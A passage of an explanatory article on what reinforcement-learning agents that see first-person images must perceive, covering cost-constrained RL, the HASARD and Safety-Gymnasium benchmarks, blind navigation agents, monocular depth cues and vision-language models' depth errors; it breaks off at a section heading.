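# Perception demands in reinforcement learning from first-person pixels: depth, spatial relations and the prediction of moving hazards

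## What the agent sees, what it is rewarded for and what it must avoid

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. An agent that learns from first-person pixels receives one colour image at each step, showing the scene from its own viewpoint, as in a first-person game. The image contains no distances or speeds, so to avoid walking off a ledge or shooting a bystander, the agent must infer from the colours how far away things are, where they are relative to one another and where the moving ones are going. Safety tasks are also hard for reasons unrelated to vision, and an agent can complete some tasks that look visual while seeing almost nothing.

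### The learning loop

Training runs in a loop. The environment, here a simulated three-dimensional world, sends the agent an observation, and the agent responds with an action such as turning left or stepping forward. The simulator then advances the world one step and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that the designer makes high when the agent does what the task requires. An episode is a series of these steps from a starting position to a finish or a time limit.

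The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. In the work discussed here, it is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The agent gets no labels for the right action or for the hazards in its images, so it learns what to recognize only through the effect on its reward.

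An agent's score is its return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a short delay lowers the return slightly. The discount also limits how far ahead consequences matter. At ten steps a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, and a penalty five seconds away keeps less than a tenth of its weight. An agent with that setting could recognise a distant danger and still have almost no incentive to steer round it yet.

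### What one image leaves out

The state is the full situation in the simulator, including where every object is and how fast it moves, even if the object is behind the agent. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent. If a single observation determines the state, the agent loses nothing by acting on the latest observation alone, and the problem is a Markov decision process. Otherwise, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

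A first-person image does not fully determine the state. The camera has a limited field of view: a horizontal angle of 90 degrees covers only a quarter of the directions around the agent, so the image does not show a creature approaching from behind. Within the field of view, near objects hide far ones (occlusion), so a pillar can conceal a bystander completely. Different places can also look alike. Murphy gives the example of an image of a door, which might match many locations in a building, each requiring a different action.

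A single frame also doesn't show how objects are moving. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, illustrate this with the video game Pong, where one screen shows the ball's position but not its direction of travel, which the player needs to place the paddle. Pong is visually simple and the whole playing field is in view, so perceiving a single frame more accurately would not reveal the direction.

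An agent can recover some of the missing information by keeping an internal state, which it updates at each step with the new observation and the action it has just taken. The simplest internal state would be a complete record of the past, but this soon takes a lot of storage and computation, so designers usually give the network a recurrent memory that compresses the past into a fixed number of values. Memory helps the agent track the ball in Pong and the bystander who has just stepped behind the pillar, but not the creature that has never crossed its view.

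Some agents do not have to see at all. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move about a cluttered floor. By default, the robot senses objects through pseudo-lidar, for which the simulator uses its list of objects to fill a ring of directional bins with readings, one ring for each kind of object. These readings therefore already encode which objects are hazards, which are goals and where they lie. Such an agent is state-based in the loose sense common in the field, meaning that it receives positions, speeds or range readings as numbers instead of an image, though not necessarily the complete state.

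### Cost, and how much of it is allowed

Safety Gym also scores harm in the usual way, with a cost that the environment returns separately from the reward. By default, the cost is 1 at any step when the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger area or knocking a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise.

Subtracting harm from the reward requires the designer to fix an exchange rate between the two in advance, and Ray and colleagues argue that there is no way to check beforehand which rate will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns to be dangerous if the penalty is too small, but may learn nothing if it is too severe, since it can avoid hitting vases by standing still. They prefer to let the designer state the acceptable amount of harm directly, as a cost budget, and have the algorithm set the exchange rate.

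Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected cost per episode and d for the budget. Constrained reinforcement learning is then the problem:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The budget applies to the average cost per episode. With d at 25, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth satisfies the constraint exactly. Stricter constraints exist, such as a limit on the probability of a bad episode or on the average cost of the worst ones, but Ray and colleagues used the plain average in their experiments. It remains common, so "safe" in this literature often means only that a policy's average cost is within the budget.

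Learning algorithms of this kind climb a single number, so the limit has to find its way into that number. The standard device is the Lagrangian, which *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives in the form

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, acts as a price on harm. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise L, and after each round it also adjusts the price:

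λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. Suppose the budget is 50, the current policy averages a cost of 80, and η is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.3 at every update for as long as the cost stays there. After five updates from zero, each unit of cost weighs as much as 1.5 units of reward, and the policy starts to give up reward to avoid it. If the average cost drops to 40, the price comes down again by 0.1 at a time.

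### One learner without a price on harm and two with one

Three algorithms with the same core recur in experiments on safe behaviour. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves a policy using reward alone, in steps of limited size. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) limits these steps with an objective that offers no further gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. In a safety study, PPO gets no information about cost, so its results show how an agent behaves without safety constraints.

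PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with the multiplier added.

PPO-PID keeps the multiplier λ but updates it differently, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) proposed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. Under the plain rule, λ accumulates past excess, so it is still high after the cost has fallen below the budget and still low when the cost starts climbing again. In one of their tasks with a four-legged robot, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of step, and the policy repeatedly broke the limit. Their solution uses proportional, integral and derivative (PID) control, a method from control engineering, which adds a term for the present excess and a term for how fast the cost is rising. This largely removed the oscillations, but *CSPO* (2026) notes that it also adds settings to tune.

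Across the 18 Safety Gym tasks that have constraints, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian earned on average about 24 per cent of PPO's return, while its excess over the safety limit was under 3 per cent of PPO's. All of these agents used lidar-style readings rather than cameras, so a large loss of reward for the sake of safety is not by itself evidence that an agent has trouble seeing.

### HASARD: the same problem through a camera

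*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, combines a cost budget with first-person vision. It runs on ViZDoom, a research platform that lets programs play scenarios in the engine of the 1993 shooting game Doom. It has six tasks, each at three levels of difficulty.

| Task | The agent earns reward for | It incurs cost for |
|---|---|---|
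| Armament Burden | bringing weapons back to the starting zone | carrying more than its weight limit |
| Remedy Rush | collecting healing items | picking up harmful items |
| Collateral Damage | destroying hostile targets with a rocket launcher | hurting neutral bystanders |
| Volcanic Venture | collecting items on platforms among lava | standing in the lava |
| Precipice Plunge | climbing down to the bottom of a cave | taking damage from falls |
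| Detonator's Dilemma | blowing up barrels | harming creatures that wander among them |

Higher levels add new elements as well as harsher settings. Depending on the task, creatures move unpredictably and the terrain shifts or changes from time to time. In a variant with hard constraints, any error brings an immediate in-game penalty.

The camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces an image 160 pixels wide and 120 high, which the software shrinks to 128 by 72 before the network receives it. At that size a column of pixels spans about 0.7 degrees on average, so a distant creature may be only a few pixels across. With three colour values per pixel, the network receives 27,648 numbers at each step. A Safety Gym robot receives far fewer numbers, but they contain the information it needs.

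HASARD can also give the agent privileged information, meaning simulator data that a deployed agent would not have. This can be a depth map, in which each pixel holds a distance, or a segmentation, in which each pixel holds the label of the object it belongs to. Researchers can use these views to test how much of the difficulty is visual.

Tomilin and colleagues present the tasks as perceptually demanding because the agent has to understand spatial relationships and predict the near future, whereas earlier visual benchmarks required only simple navigation. In the notes that accompany the HASARD software on PyPI, the developers say that high reward is straightforward to achieve and that the difficulty is achieving it within the safety budget. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different reasons why an agent might fail. In Armament Burden, for example, whether the agent exceeds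 its weight limit depends mostly on what it has already picked up, and much less on the scene in front of it.

### Three visual demands, and a journey that may need none of them

Depth is the distance from the agent to whatever it sees. At every ledge in Precipice Plunge, the agent needs to know how far down the ground is to decide whether to jump, and little else about the scene matters.

Spatial relations concern the distances between objects other than the agent. In Detonator's Dilemma, the agent has to judge whether a creature is close to a barrel. It can't tell this just from its own distance to each, because two objects five metres away may be touching, or they may be ten metres apart on opposite sides of the agent.

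Predicting movement requires information about change over time as well as depth. A pedestrian at the kerb sees a car 50 metres away. If the car is parked, the pedestrian can take their time crossing. If it is approaching at 50 kilometres an hour, it will arrive in under four seconds. A photograph might look identical in the two cases, and even a perfect depth measurement would not distinguish them. Collateral Damage requires similar prediction to protect bystanders, because a rocket takes time to arrive and a bystander may have walked into its path by then.

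By contrast, in PointGoal navigation, a standard test for simulated robots, the agent receives the coordinates of its destination relative to its starting point. It can therefore get there without vision if nothing is in the way.

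## Why an agent can reach a goal while seeing little or nothing

A PointGoal episode starts the agent at a random spot in an unfamiliar building, with an instruction that amounts to "go 5 metres north and 2 metres west". The straight line to that point is usually blocked, perhaps by two walls and a kitchen counter. The agent can still get there without a camera, because the task supplies most of the information it would otherwise need a camera to get.

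### What the position sensor and the reward supply

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical version of the task. The agent can step forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees to either side, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of the goal in no more than 2,000 steps. At every step, a GPS+Compass sensor gives the agent its exact position relative to the starting point and the direction it faces. An agent at (3, 2) with a goal at (5, 2) can work out by subtraction that the goal is 2 metres away, and in which direction. The agent doesn't need sight to decide when to stop either, because it receives a separate reading of its distance from the goal, capped at half a metre. Without this reading, agents did not learn to stop reliably.

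The reward guides the agent in a similar way. On every step except the last, the agent receives

r = (d_before − d_after) − 0.001,

where d is the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal. Stopping at the goal earns 2.5. Because d follows corridors and doorways, an agent that heads straight for a goal just behind a wall loses reward with each step if the only door lies the other way. During training, then, the reward carries information about the floor plan that none of the agent's sensors has picked up. It also arrives at every step, so the agent never has to stumble on a distant goal by luck before it can start learning. In the test buildings there is no reward, and the agent has to rely on the habits it formed in training.

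The same formula barely penalizes collisions. Ignoring discounting, the progress terms on a 10-metre trip add up to about 10 however much the agent wanders, because it regains on the way back whatever it lost by straying. A detour of 100 steps reduces the total reward by 0.1. The formula has no collision term, so a step straight into a wall earns no progress reward and incurs the usual step penalty of 0.001.

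A camera then serves only to show the agent an obstacle before it touches it and which way around is shorter. Both save time, but an agent can reach the goal without either.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar buildings

Wijmans and colleagues gave their agent no camera, only a sensor for its position and heading. They trained a network with recurrent memory for about two billion steps in 483 scanned indoor scenes, using a version of PPO that spreads the work over many processors. They then tested it on 1,008 trips of 1.2 to 30 metres in 18 new scenes. The shortest path was always at least a tenth longer than the straight line, so the agent could never reach the goal by turning towards it and walking straight ahead.

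The blind agents reached 95.1 per cent of the goals, and an agent with a depth camera, from earlier work, reached 94.0 per cent. The sighted agent took more efficient routes. SPL, the usual measure of path efficiency, scores each successful trip as the shortest path length divided by the length of the path taken, scores failures as zero, and averages over all trips. The blind agents scored 62.9 per cent and the sighted agent 83.0 per cent. For completed trips alone, the figures are about 66 and 88 per cent.

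The sighted agent had trained on a different and larger set of buildings, which should have favoured it. This makes it more striking that the two agents reached the goal equally often, but it also means the 20-point gap in efficiency may not be due to sight alone.

To put the blind agents' result in context, the researchers ran a "Bug" algorithm, a hand-written rule that heads for the goal until it hits a wall, follows the wall until it gets round, and then heads for the goal again. They also gave it the better direction, left or right, at each wall. It reached every goal, with a path efficiency of 46.0 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence of how well the blind agents navigate, and they are right about efficiency. But with that help, a rule without vision or learning can reach every goal in these buildings, so arriving is not a demanding test of perception.

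The blind agents relied on memory instead of sight. When the researchers restricted the network to its latest observation, success fell to nearly zero. An agent that has just walked into a wall has almost the same position, heading and goal as it did a moment before, so without a record of earlier attempts it has little basis for choosing a different action. Performance improved as the researchers allowed the network more history, up to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent covers 89 metres on average.

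This memory holds something like a map. The researchers copied an agent's final memory into a second blind agent and sent it from the same start to the same goal. The second agent skipped the first agent's dead ends and cut across floor the first had never crossed. Its path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, about what the best sighted agents achieve in a new building. An otherwise identical agent with an empty memory scored 13 points lower. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in the memories of agents with depth cameras. They conjecture that an agent builds a map only when the task has no easier solution, and a camera may provide one.

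### Finding obstacles by touch

The blind agents have no touch sensor, but they can infer contact. If an agent tries to step forward and its position changes less than expected, it has hit something. Wijmans and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to detect from an agent's memory whether its last action caused a collision. The classifier was right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With only ten of the memory's 3,072 values, accuracy was still 96 per cent.

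The agents put this to use by following walls. They spend most of an episode close to one, even though the reward favours speed and the quickest route usually keeps clear of walls. This is sensible in an unknown building, because the wall an agent has just touched is the only part of the layout it can rely on, and following it often leads to an opening. The habit doesn't form if the building is always the same. Agents trained in a single building with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes, and they reached every goal in that building but none in a new one.

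A collision penalty undermines the wall-following strategy. If each contact subtracts 1 from the reward, the agent loses reward for every piece of its map, and if the first contact ends the episode, it cannot build the map at all. (A blind agent is therefore a useful check on any environment that is supposed to test vision.) The strategy also fails if the hazard moves. One contact with a wall remains useful for the rest of the episode because the wall stays in place, but bumping into a pedestrian reveals only where the pedestrian was, and by then the harm has happened.

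### The dispute over Safety-Gymnasium's vision tasks

Safety benchmarks usually penalize contact, so an agent can't feel its way along the walls. They may still demand little of its vision, and researchers disagree about how much Safety-Gymnasium, an extension of Safety Gym, demands. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added a suite of five tasks in which the agent receives colour images, with or without depth. In three of them, a robot works on a construction site, where it operates machines, docks at marked positions or pushes a box to a target. The other two take place on racetracks.

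Each task has three levels, and the higher ones mostly add things to avoid. Safety-Gymnasium's *BuildingButton* has four machines to operate and no costs at its lowest level. The next level adds four other robots and four risk areas, and the highest has six robots and eight areas. At the higher levels, the agent incurs a cost when it touches a robot, enters a risk area or presses the wrong machine. In Safety-Gymnasium's *FormulaOne*, the goal is always the next checkpoint on the track, and the two higher levels have 200 barriers scattered along the way. As in PointGoal, the agent receives a reward for each bit of progress.

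Tomilin and colleagues, who offer HASARD as an alternative, argue that all these tasks reduce to navigation in two dimensions. The tasks involve no vertical movement, the agent only has to reach a target without hitting anything, and the hazards either stand still or follow predetermined paths. They add that the few moving entities in the construction-site tasks follow fixed patterns, and that nothing else changes unless the agent changes it.

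According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* documentation, the moving objects "move autonomously according to a certain pattern", although contact with the agent can alter their course. An agent that meets the same pattern in thousands of episodes could memorise it and have little need to predict movement from what it sees. Layouts are also fairly repetitive. In *Race*, the agent always starts within a patch less than half a metre across, and the goal isn't listed among the things that vary between episodes. The agent's initial heading does vary, as do the exact positions of the seven hazard areas at the higher levels. An agent might therefore memorise most of the route, like the blind agents in their single building, and need the camera mainly to get its bearings and steer round those areas.

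In other respects the criticism goes too far. On a flat floor the agent doesn't have to judge drops, but it still has to work out from an image how far away a barrier is. The hardest version of the box task requires pushing a box past fuel drums, which involves the distance between the box and the drums as well as the agent's distance from each. The developers also say the agent needs the camera in the hardest level of *Race* because it cannot find the best path from the reward alone. This is plausible if the reward measures straight-line distance, because an agent on the correct route then loses reward wherever the track bends away from the goal. A reward based on walkable-path distance, as in PointGoal, would have led it round the bend.

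Ji and colleagues present the tasks mainly as more realistic than the basic geometric shapes of Safety Gym, which is a claim about appearance more than about prediction or spatial reasoning. Their experiments do not show how much the tasks depend on sight, because the 54 environments they used comprised 40 navigation tasks and 14 velocity tasks, with none from the vision suite. Comparing agents with and without images would be easy, since every task in the suite also runs with numerical readings in place of images, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Vision* documentation.

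### When navigation does require sight

PointGoal gives the agent an unusual amount of help, and the task gets harder when researchers remove any of it, so these results don't mean that navigation is easy in general.

Without the position sensor, an agent with a camera has to work out its own movement from changes in the image, and its errors accumulate. If its estimate of its heading is off by 5 degrees, it will be 1.7 metres off course after a 20-metre walk, more than eight times the distance from the goal within which it has to stop. Learning agents can cope with imperfect sensing. Wijmans and colleagues note that Partsey and colleagues extended near-perfect PointGoal results to more realistic sensors and actuators in 2022. But simulations still commonly give agents their exact positions. *ERA* (November 2026) estimates depth from colour images but still takes its position from the simulator.

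Object-goal navigation also requires the agent to recognise its goal. The agent receives the name of a category instead of coordinates, and has to find an example in an unfamiliar building and stop close to it. HM3D, a standard benchmark built from scans of real buildings, uses six categories: chair, bed, plant, toilet, sofa and television. *GLAM* (2026), from September, reported success in 86.9 per cent of episodes on half of this benchmark, with a path efficiency of 48.4 per cent. The navigation model in *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), from June, succeeded in 75.6 per cent of episodes on the second version of HM3D. *EffiNav* (2026) puts the average walking distance to the goal at 7.6 metres. Agents with cameras therefore find a nearby object less often than the blind agents found coordinates up to 30 metres away.

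Part of this shortfall comes from searching, since the agent doesn't know which room the sofa is in and couldn't see through walls even with perfect vision. But recognition seems to matter too. On a benchmark with free-form category names, the same Qwen model succeeded in only 53 to 60 per cent of episodes, although the goals there are closer, at 5.8 metres on average. The agent also has to recognise that it has arrived, which a PointGoal agent can tell from its sensor. *CSG-Nav* (2026) treats false arrivals, in which an agent stops without having reached the target object, as a separate problem.

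Neither success nor path efficiency penalises collisions, so an agent could score well on these benchmarks while scraping along the furniture. *RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) ends the episode at the first collision. The agent still receives the coordinates of its goal, now relative to its current position, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. Episodes take place in scans of real interiors where all obstacles are static. Each episode has up to 32 goals in a row, each 4 to 8 metres from where the agent is when it receives that goal. The table gives results for 50 scenes that the agents had not trained in.

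| Agent | Goals reached, out of 32 | Collisions per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| NoMaD-PointGoal (learns by imitation) | 4.52 | 31.0 |
| PPO | 8.68 | 15.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9.02 | 13.7 |
| DD-PPO | 13.90 | 8.7 |
| DD-PPO with estimated depth | 20.79 | 3.6 |
| DD-PPO with true depth | 22.99 | 1.8 |

DD-PPO is the distributed version of PPO that Wijmans and colleagues used for their blind agents. Here it had a camera and reached the first goal in 88.6 per cent of episodes. Lee and colleagues contrast its results with its nearly perfect record when collisions are ignored, and conclude that collision-aware navigation remains unsolved. Physical robots do even worse. In a small trial of 20 episodes in offices and a house, the imitation-learning agent had 196 collisions per kilometre after training only on simulated data.

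The table also suggests that many of the collisions happened because the agents misjudged how close things were. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an explicit penalty for collisions, had only slightly fewer than plain PPO and stayed far above the expected-cost limit of 0.0001 that the researchers had set. Plain PPO already had a reason to be careful, since a collision reduced its reward by 0.1 and ended its chance of reaching further goals. Better information about distance helped far more. When the researchers gave DD-PPO a depth map that a pretrained network had estimated from the same colour image, collisions per kilometre fell by 59 per cent. With true depth from the simulator, they fell by 79 per cent. Misjudged distance can't explain all the collisions, because even with true depth the average episode ended after 23 of the 32 goals.

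## Judging distance from a flat image

An estimated depth map cut collisions by more than half in RVN-Bench, although it was computed from the colour image that the agent already had. The depth network added information learned from other scenes, which was necessary because a single image doesn't determine the distance to anything in it.

### Why size and distance come mixed together

The standard model of a camera is a pinhole. Light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through one small hole and lands on a flat image. Let f be the distance from the hole to the image, measured in pixels (the focal length). An object of width W that faces the camera at depth Z forms a triangle with the hole, and its picture, p pixels wide, forms a smaller triangle with the same angles. The sides are therefore in proportion:

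p / f = W / Z, so p = fW / Z.

The field of view determines f. HASARD's network receives an image 128 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, so half the image is 64 pixels and half the angle is 45 degrees. Since the tangent of 45 degrees is 1, f is 64. According to *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026), the pinhole model works well for real lenses up to a field of view of about 90 degrees. Depth here means distance straight ahead, so an object at the edge of the image with a depth of 256 is 362 units away.

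In Doom, where the player is 56 units tall, an object 40 units wide spans 64 × 40 / 256 = 10 pixels at a depth of 256 units. An object 80 units wide at 512 units also spans 10 pixels, and so does one 20 units wide at 128. The width in pixels depends only on the ratio of size to distance. A sharper camera would measure that ratio more precisely, but infinitely many combinations of size and distance would still fit it.

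### What one pixel is worth

Suppose the agent has learned that the object is 40 units wide. It can then turn the formula round, Z = fW / p, and read off the distance. Differentiating with respect to p gives the error in Z that results from an error of Δp pixels:

ΔZ ≈ (fW / p²) Δp = (Z² / fW) Δp.

An error of one pixel therefore changes the distance estimate by Z² / fW units, or Z² / 2560 when f is 64 and W is 40.

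| Distance | Width in the image | Effect of one pixel of error |
|---|---|---|
| 128 units | 20 pixels | 6 units (5 per cent) |
| 256 units | 10 pixels | 26 units (10 per cent) |
| 512 units | 5 pixels | 102 units (20 per cent) |
| 744 units | 3.4 pixels | 216 units (29 per cent) |

Doubling the distance to an object quadruples the error in estimating that distance from an image. *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), a survey of traffic cameras, reports the same quadratic growth and recommends longer lenses and larger reference objects, but an agent in HASARD can't change its lens or the size of the objects it sees.

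The formula is an approximation, and it misses an asymmetry when images are small. If the object at 744 units looks one pixel too wide, the agent places it at about 577 units, which is 167 too near. If it looks one pixel too narrow, the agent places it at about 1,049, which is 305 too far. Overestimating the distance is also the more dangerous error for an agent trying to keep clear of the object.

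These figures describe one cue in one frame, and the agent can do better by measuring more finely than a whole pixel and combining several measurements. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) estimates the distance to a car from the lettering on its number plate, whose size is fixed by regulation, and puts the error in measuring a letter at about half a pixel. Stroke thickness and the gaps between letters give two more estimates from the same plate. In a related analysis, *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026), averaging over n letters divides the measurement error by √n, so using four letters halves it.

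Combining many frames can also improve a distance estimate. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describes a system that relies on the car ahead having the same physical width in every frame. The system refines its estimate of that width over many frames, then compares it with the car's width in the latest image. An agent with recurrent memory could learn to do something similar, but it would have to keep moving. In a simulator without camera noise, an agent standing still in front of a motionless object gets the same rounding error at every step, so averaging over frames doesn't reduce the error.

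An agent also rarely needs an exact distance to something far away. Once it has halved the distance, a one-pixel error throws off its distance estimate by only a quarter as much. Low image resolution does the most harm when the agent must commit to an action while still far away, as when it fires a rocket across a room.

### Cues that separate size from distance

The benchmark *DepthCues* (2024) tests image networks on six cues that people use to see depth in a single picture: height in the picture, light and shadow, occlusion, perspective, size and texture. Some of these need a sharper image than HASARD provides. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) lists only the vertical position and apparent size of objects as likely to be useful in a set of driving images, partly because the resolution was too low for texture.

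The worked example relies on known size. It assumes that the agent recognises the object, that all objects of that kind are equally large and that nothing hides part of the outline. Doom normally meets the second assumption, because its engine draws each type of creature at one fixed size. But if a pillar covers half of a creature 256 units away, the visible half spans 5 pixels, and an agent relying on width alone would place the creature at 512 units. An error in the assumed size is less serious. As *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* points out, such an error scales every distance by the same factor, which a single reference measurement can correct. A learning agent may not need the correction, since it can learn directly that a creature 10 pixels wide is close enough to be dangerous.

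An agent can also judge the distance to an unfamiliar object from where it touches the ground. On a flat floor, the base of a distant object appears closer to the horizon than the base of a near one. If the camera is at height H, an object's base appears y = fH / Z rows below the horizon, so Z = fH / y. This calculation requires the height of the agent's camera instead of the size of the object. *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) treats this cue and apparent size as the two most relevant for recovering an object's depth.

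The ground cue needs a flat floor, a visible point of contact and an accurate horizon, and Stein and colleagues name errors in these as the main sources of error in range. Even small errors matter in HASARD's image. Shrinking it from 120 rows to 72 reduces the vertical focal length to about 48 pixels. With Doom's usual eye height of 41 units, the feet of a creature 256 units away appear 7.7 rows below the horizon, and those of a creature 744 units away only 2.6 rows below. If the camera tilts by 3 degrees and the agent doesn't allow for it, the horizon moves by 2.5 rows, nearly the farther creature's entire offset. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* reports that the same tilt causes an error of only 0.14 per cent in the size cue. An agent that uses both cues therefore has some protection if either fails.

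To use occlusion, an agent only needs to recognize which object's outline is interrupted. If a pillar hides part of a creature, the pillar is nearer. But the creature could be just behind the pillar or at the far end of the hall, because occlusion shows the order of objects but not the distance between them.

Parallax comes from the agent's own movement, or ego-motion. If the agent steps sideways by a distance B, a stationary point at depth Z shifts across the image by fB / Z pixels, so near things shift more than far ones. A one-pixel error in the shift causes a depth error of Z² / fB units. This is the earlier formula with the length of the step in place of the object's width, so a sidestep of 40 units gives the same depth precision as knowing that the object is 40 units wide. The agent has to know how far it moved and match the same point in both images, and the point must not have moved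 between them.

Walking forwards also helps the agent judge distance, because objects grow in the image as it approaches. The object that spans 10 pixels at 256 units spans 11.9 after the agent has advanced 40 units. *DMODE* (2022) estimates distance from this growth. The method doesn't require knowing what the object is, but it does require an assumption about how the object moves. If both the object and the camera move at constant velocity, the distance remains undetermined, because an object twice as large, twice as far away and closing twice as fast would produce the same images. The agent can resolve this ambiguity by speeding up or slowing down. Even at constant velocity, it can tell roughly how soon the object will arrive.

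### When a misjudged drop becomes an injury

Precipice Plunge, the HASARD task in which the agent climbs down a cave, turns errors in depth into cost almost directly. A fall of up to 96 units does no damage. Beyond that, the damage is

0.1 × (drop − 96).

A drop of 192 units therefore carries a penalty of 9.6. Two drops of 96 units take the agent just as far down without penalty, so the agent benefits from noticing an intermediate ledge. An agent that overestimates a drop passes up a safe descent and loses some reward or time. If it underestimates a drop of 150 units as 90 and descends, it incurs a penalty of 5.4.

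The cues that work on a level floor are weak at the edge of a ledge. The formula for ground contact uses the camera's height above the floor, but at a ledge the agent doesn't know how far down the lower floor is. If a patch of floor appears 24 rows below the horizon, in an image with a vertical focal length of 48 and an eye height of 41, it could be level with the agent's feet and 82 units away. It could also be 96 units lower and 274 away, which is a safe drop, or 192 units lower and 466 away, which is an unsafe one.

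If the agent walks 20 units towards the patch, the level floor slides down the image by 7.7 rows, the floor 96 units below by 1.9 and the floor 192 units below by 1.1. Moving therefore makes it easy to tell that there is a drop. To tell the safe drop from the harmful one, the agent must detect a difference of less than one row or use another visual cue, such as the visible height of a wall.

The place where the agent would land is also usually out of sight. With the camera level, the bottom edge of the image points about 37 degrees below the horizontal. At the edge of a 96-unit drop, the agent can therefore see the floor below only from about 183 units ahead. It has to look down to see anything closer, and Doom's renderer then shifts the picture vertically instead of tilting the camera, which stretches whatever lies far below. An agent trained in the game can learn to interpret this distorted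 view, but a depth network trained on ordinary photographs might misjudge it.

How much an agent needs to judge distance depends on the level. If all the steps have the same height, it could learn that stepping off is safe without estimating the drop. The text of the HASARD paper and its table of settings give conflicting descriptions of the levels, so it is best to check the released software to see which drops an agent faced.

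### Large models and the shape of a scene

A big enough network might learn all these cues from experience. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have trained on far more pictures than any agent in Doom. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested whether these models judge a scene by its real layout or by how it looks in the flat image.

Dan rendered scenes of four to eight simple solids on a grey floor, and models had to classify statements about each scene as true or false. The images measured 768 by 768 pixels, so coarse resolution was not the problem, and the solids varied in size, so known sizes gave no clue to distance. In one scene a pink cube 1.12 units wide would fit through a 1.85-unit gap between two other objects. It looks much too wide because it is nearer, spanning 132 pixels in the image while the gap spans 60. Comparing the two pixel widths without correcting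 for depth gives the wrong answer.

The statements covered five relations, such as which of two objects is taller and whether one fits between two others. For each relation, Dan chose a simple comparison in the flat picture and balanced the statements so that this comparison gave the right answer for exactly half of them. Dan calls the difference in a model's accuracy between the two halves the shortcut gap, and it measures how closely the model's answers follow that comparison.

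Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort, answered 76 to 86 per cent of the statements correctly, but their accuracy was 18 to 37 percentage points lower on the misleading ones. Two of the relations inflate this gap because their misleading statements were also harder for other reasons. Without them, the gap was 7 to 29 points. On whether an object fits through an opening, GPT-5.5 got only 33 per cent of the misleading statements of medium difficulty right, which is worse than guessing. The models were much better at deciding which of two objects was closer, and showed no sign of picking the one that covered more pixels.

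Dan then gave the models the same scenes in other forms to find out where they went wrong. When text alongside the image gave exact pixel measurements and each object's depth, the gap on the fitting question fell from 32 to 10 points for Opus 5.5, from 65 to 17 for GPT-5.5 and from 45 to 20 for Gemini. Given ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, all three models answered at least 99 per cent of all the statements correctly. They could reason about the layout once they had it, but had trouble working it out from the image.

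The models' overhead maps of each scene show the same weakness. The models mostly placed objects in the right order from near to far, but too close together in depth. At medium difficulty, GPT-5.5's maps had 61 per cent of the true depth relative to width, which is what one gets by copying positions straight from the image. Opus 5.5's had 83 per cent. Humans also correct only partly for this compression, by roughly half on Dan's reading of earlier experiments, so it would be strange to demand perfect maps from the models.

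More reasoning reduced the errors, and high effort brought Opus 5.5's gap on the fitting question down to 10 points. The models made some of the same mistakes with photographs. In a standard set of 600, the object lower in the frame was farther away in 15 per cent of cases, and those cases accounted for 60 to 82 per cent of the three models' errors about depth. But when Dan stood objects on pedestals so that height in the picture was misleading, the models were right 47 times out of 48, so they don't rely only on height.

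A network may also contain better depth information than its answers suggest. Dan trained a linear formula to predict each object's depth from the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. The predictions accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in depth, while in the maps the model drew, the ratio of depth to width was only a quarter of its true value. However, the formula had the advantage of being trained on the correct positions, and a similar formula did almost as well using only pixel measurements. So the information reached the model, but the model may not have worked out the layout.

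Unlike these models, an agent in HASARD never has to state a distance, can move to get a better view, and trains only in one game, whose objects keep their sizes. It may therefore learn a narrow rule that works where a general model fails. But Dan's results make it hard to believe that experience with images alone is enough to produce an accurate sense of depth.

### Giving the agent depth directly

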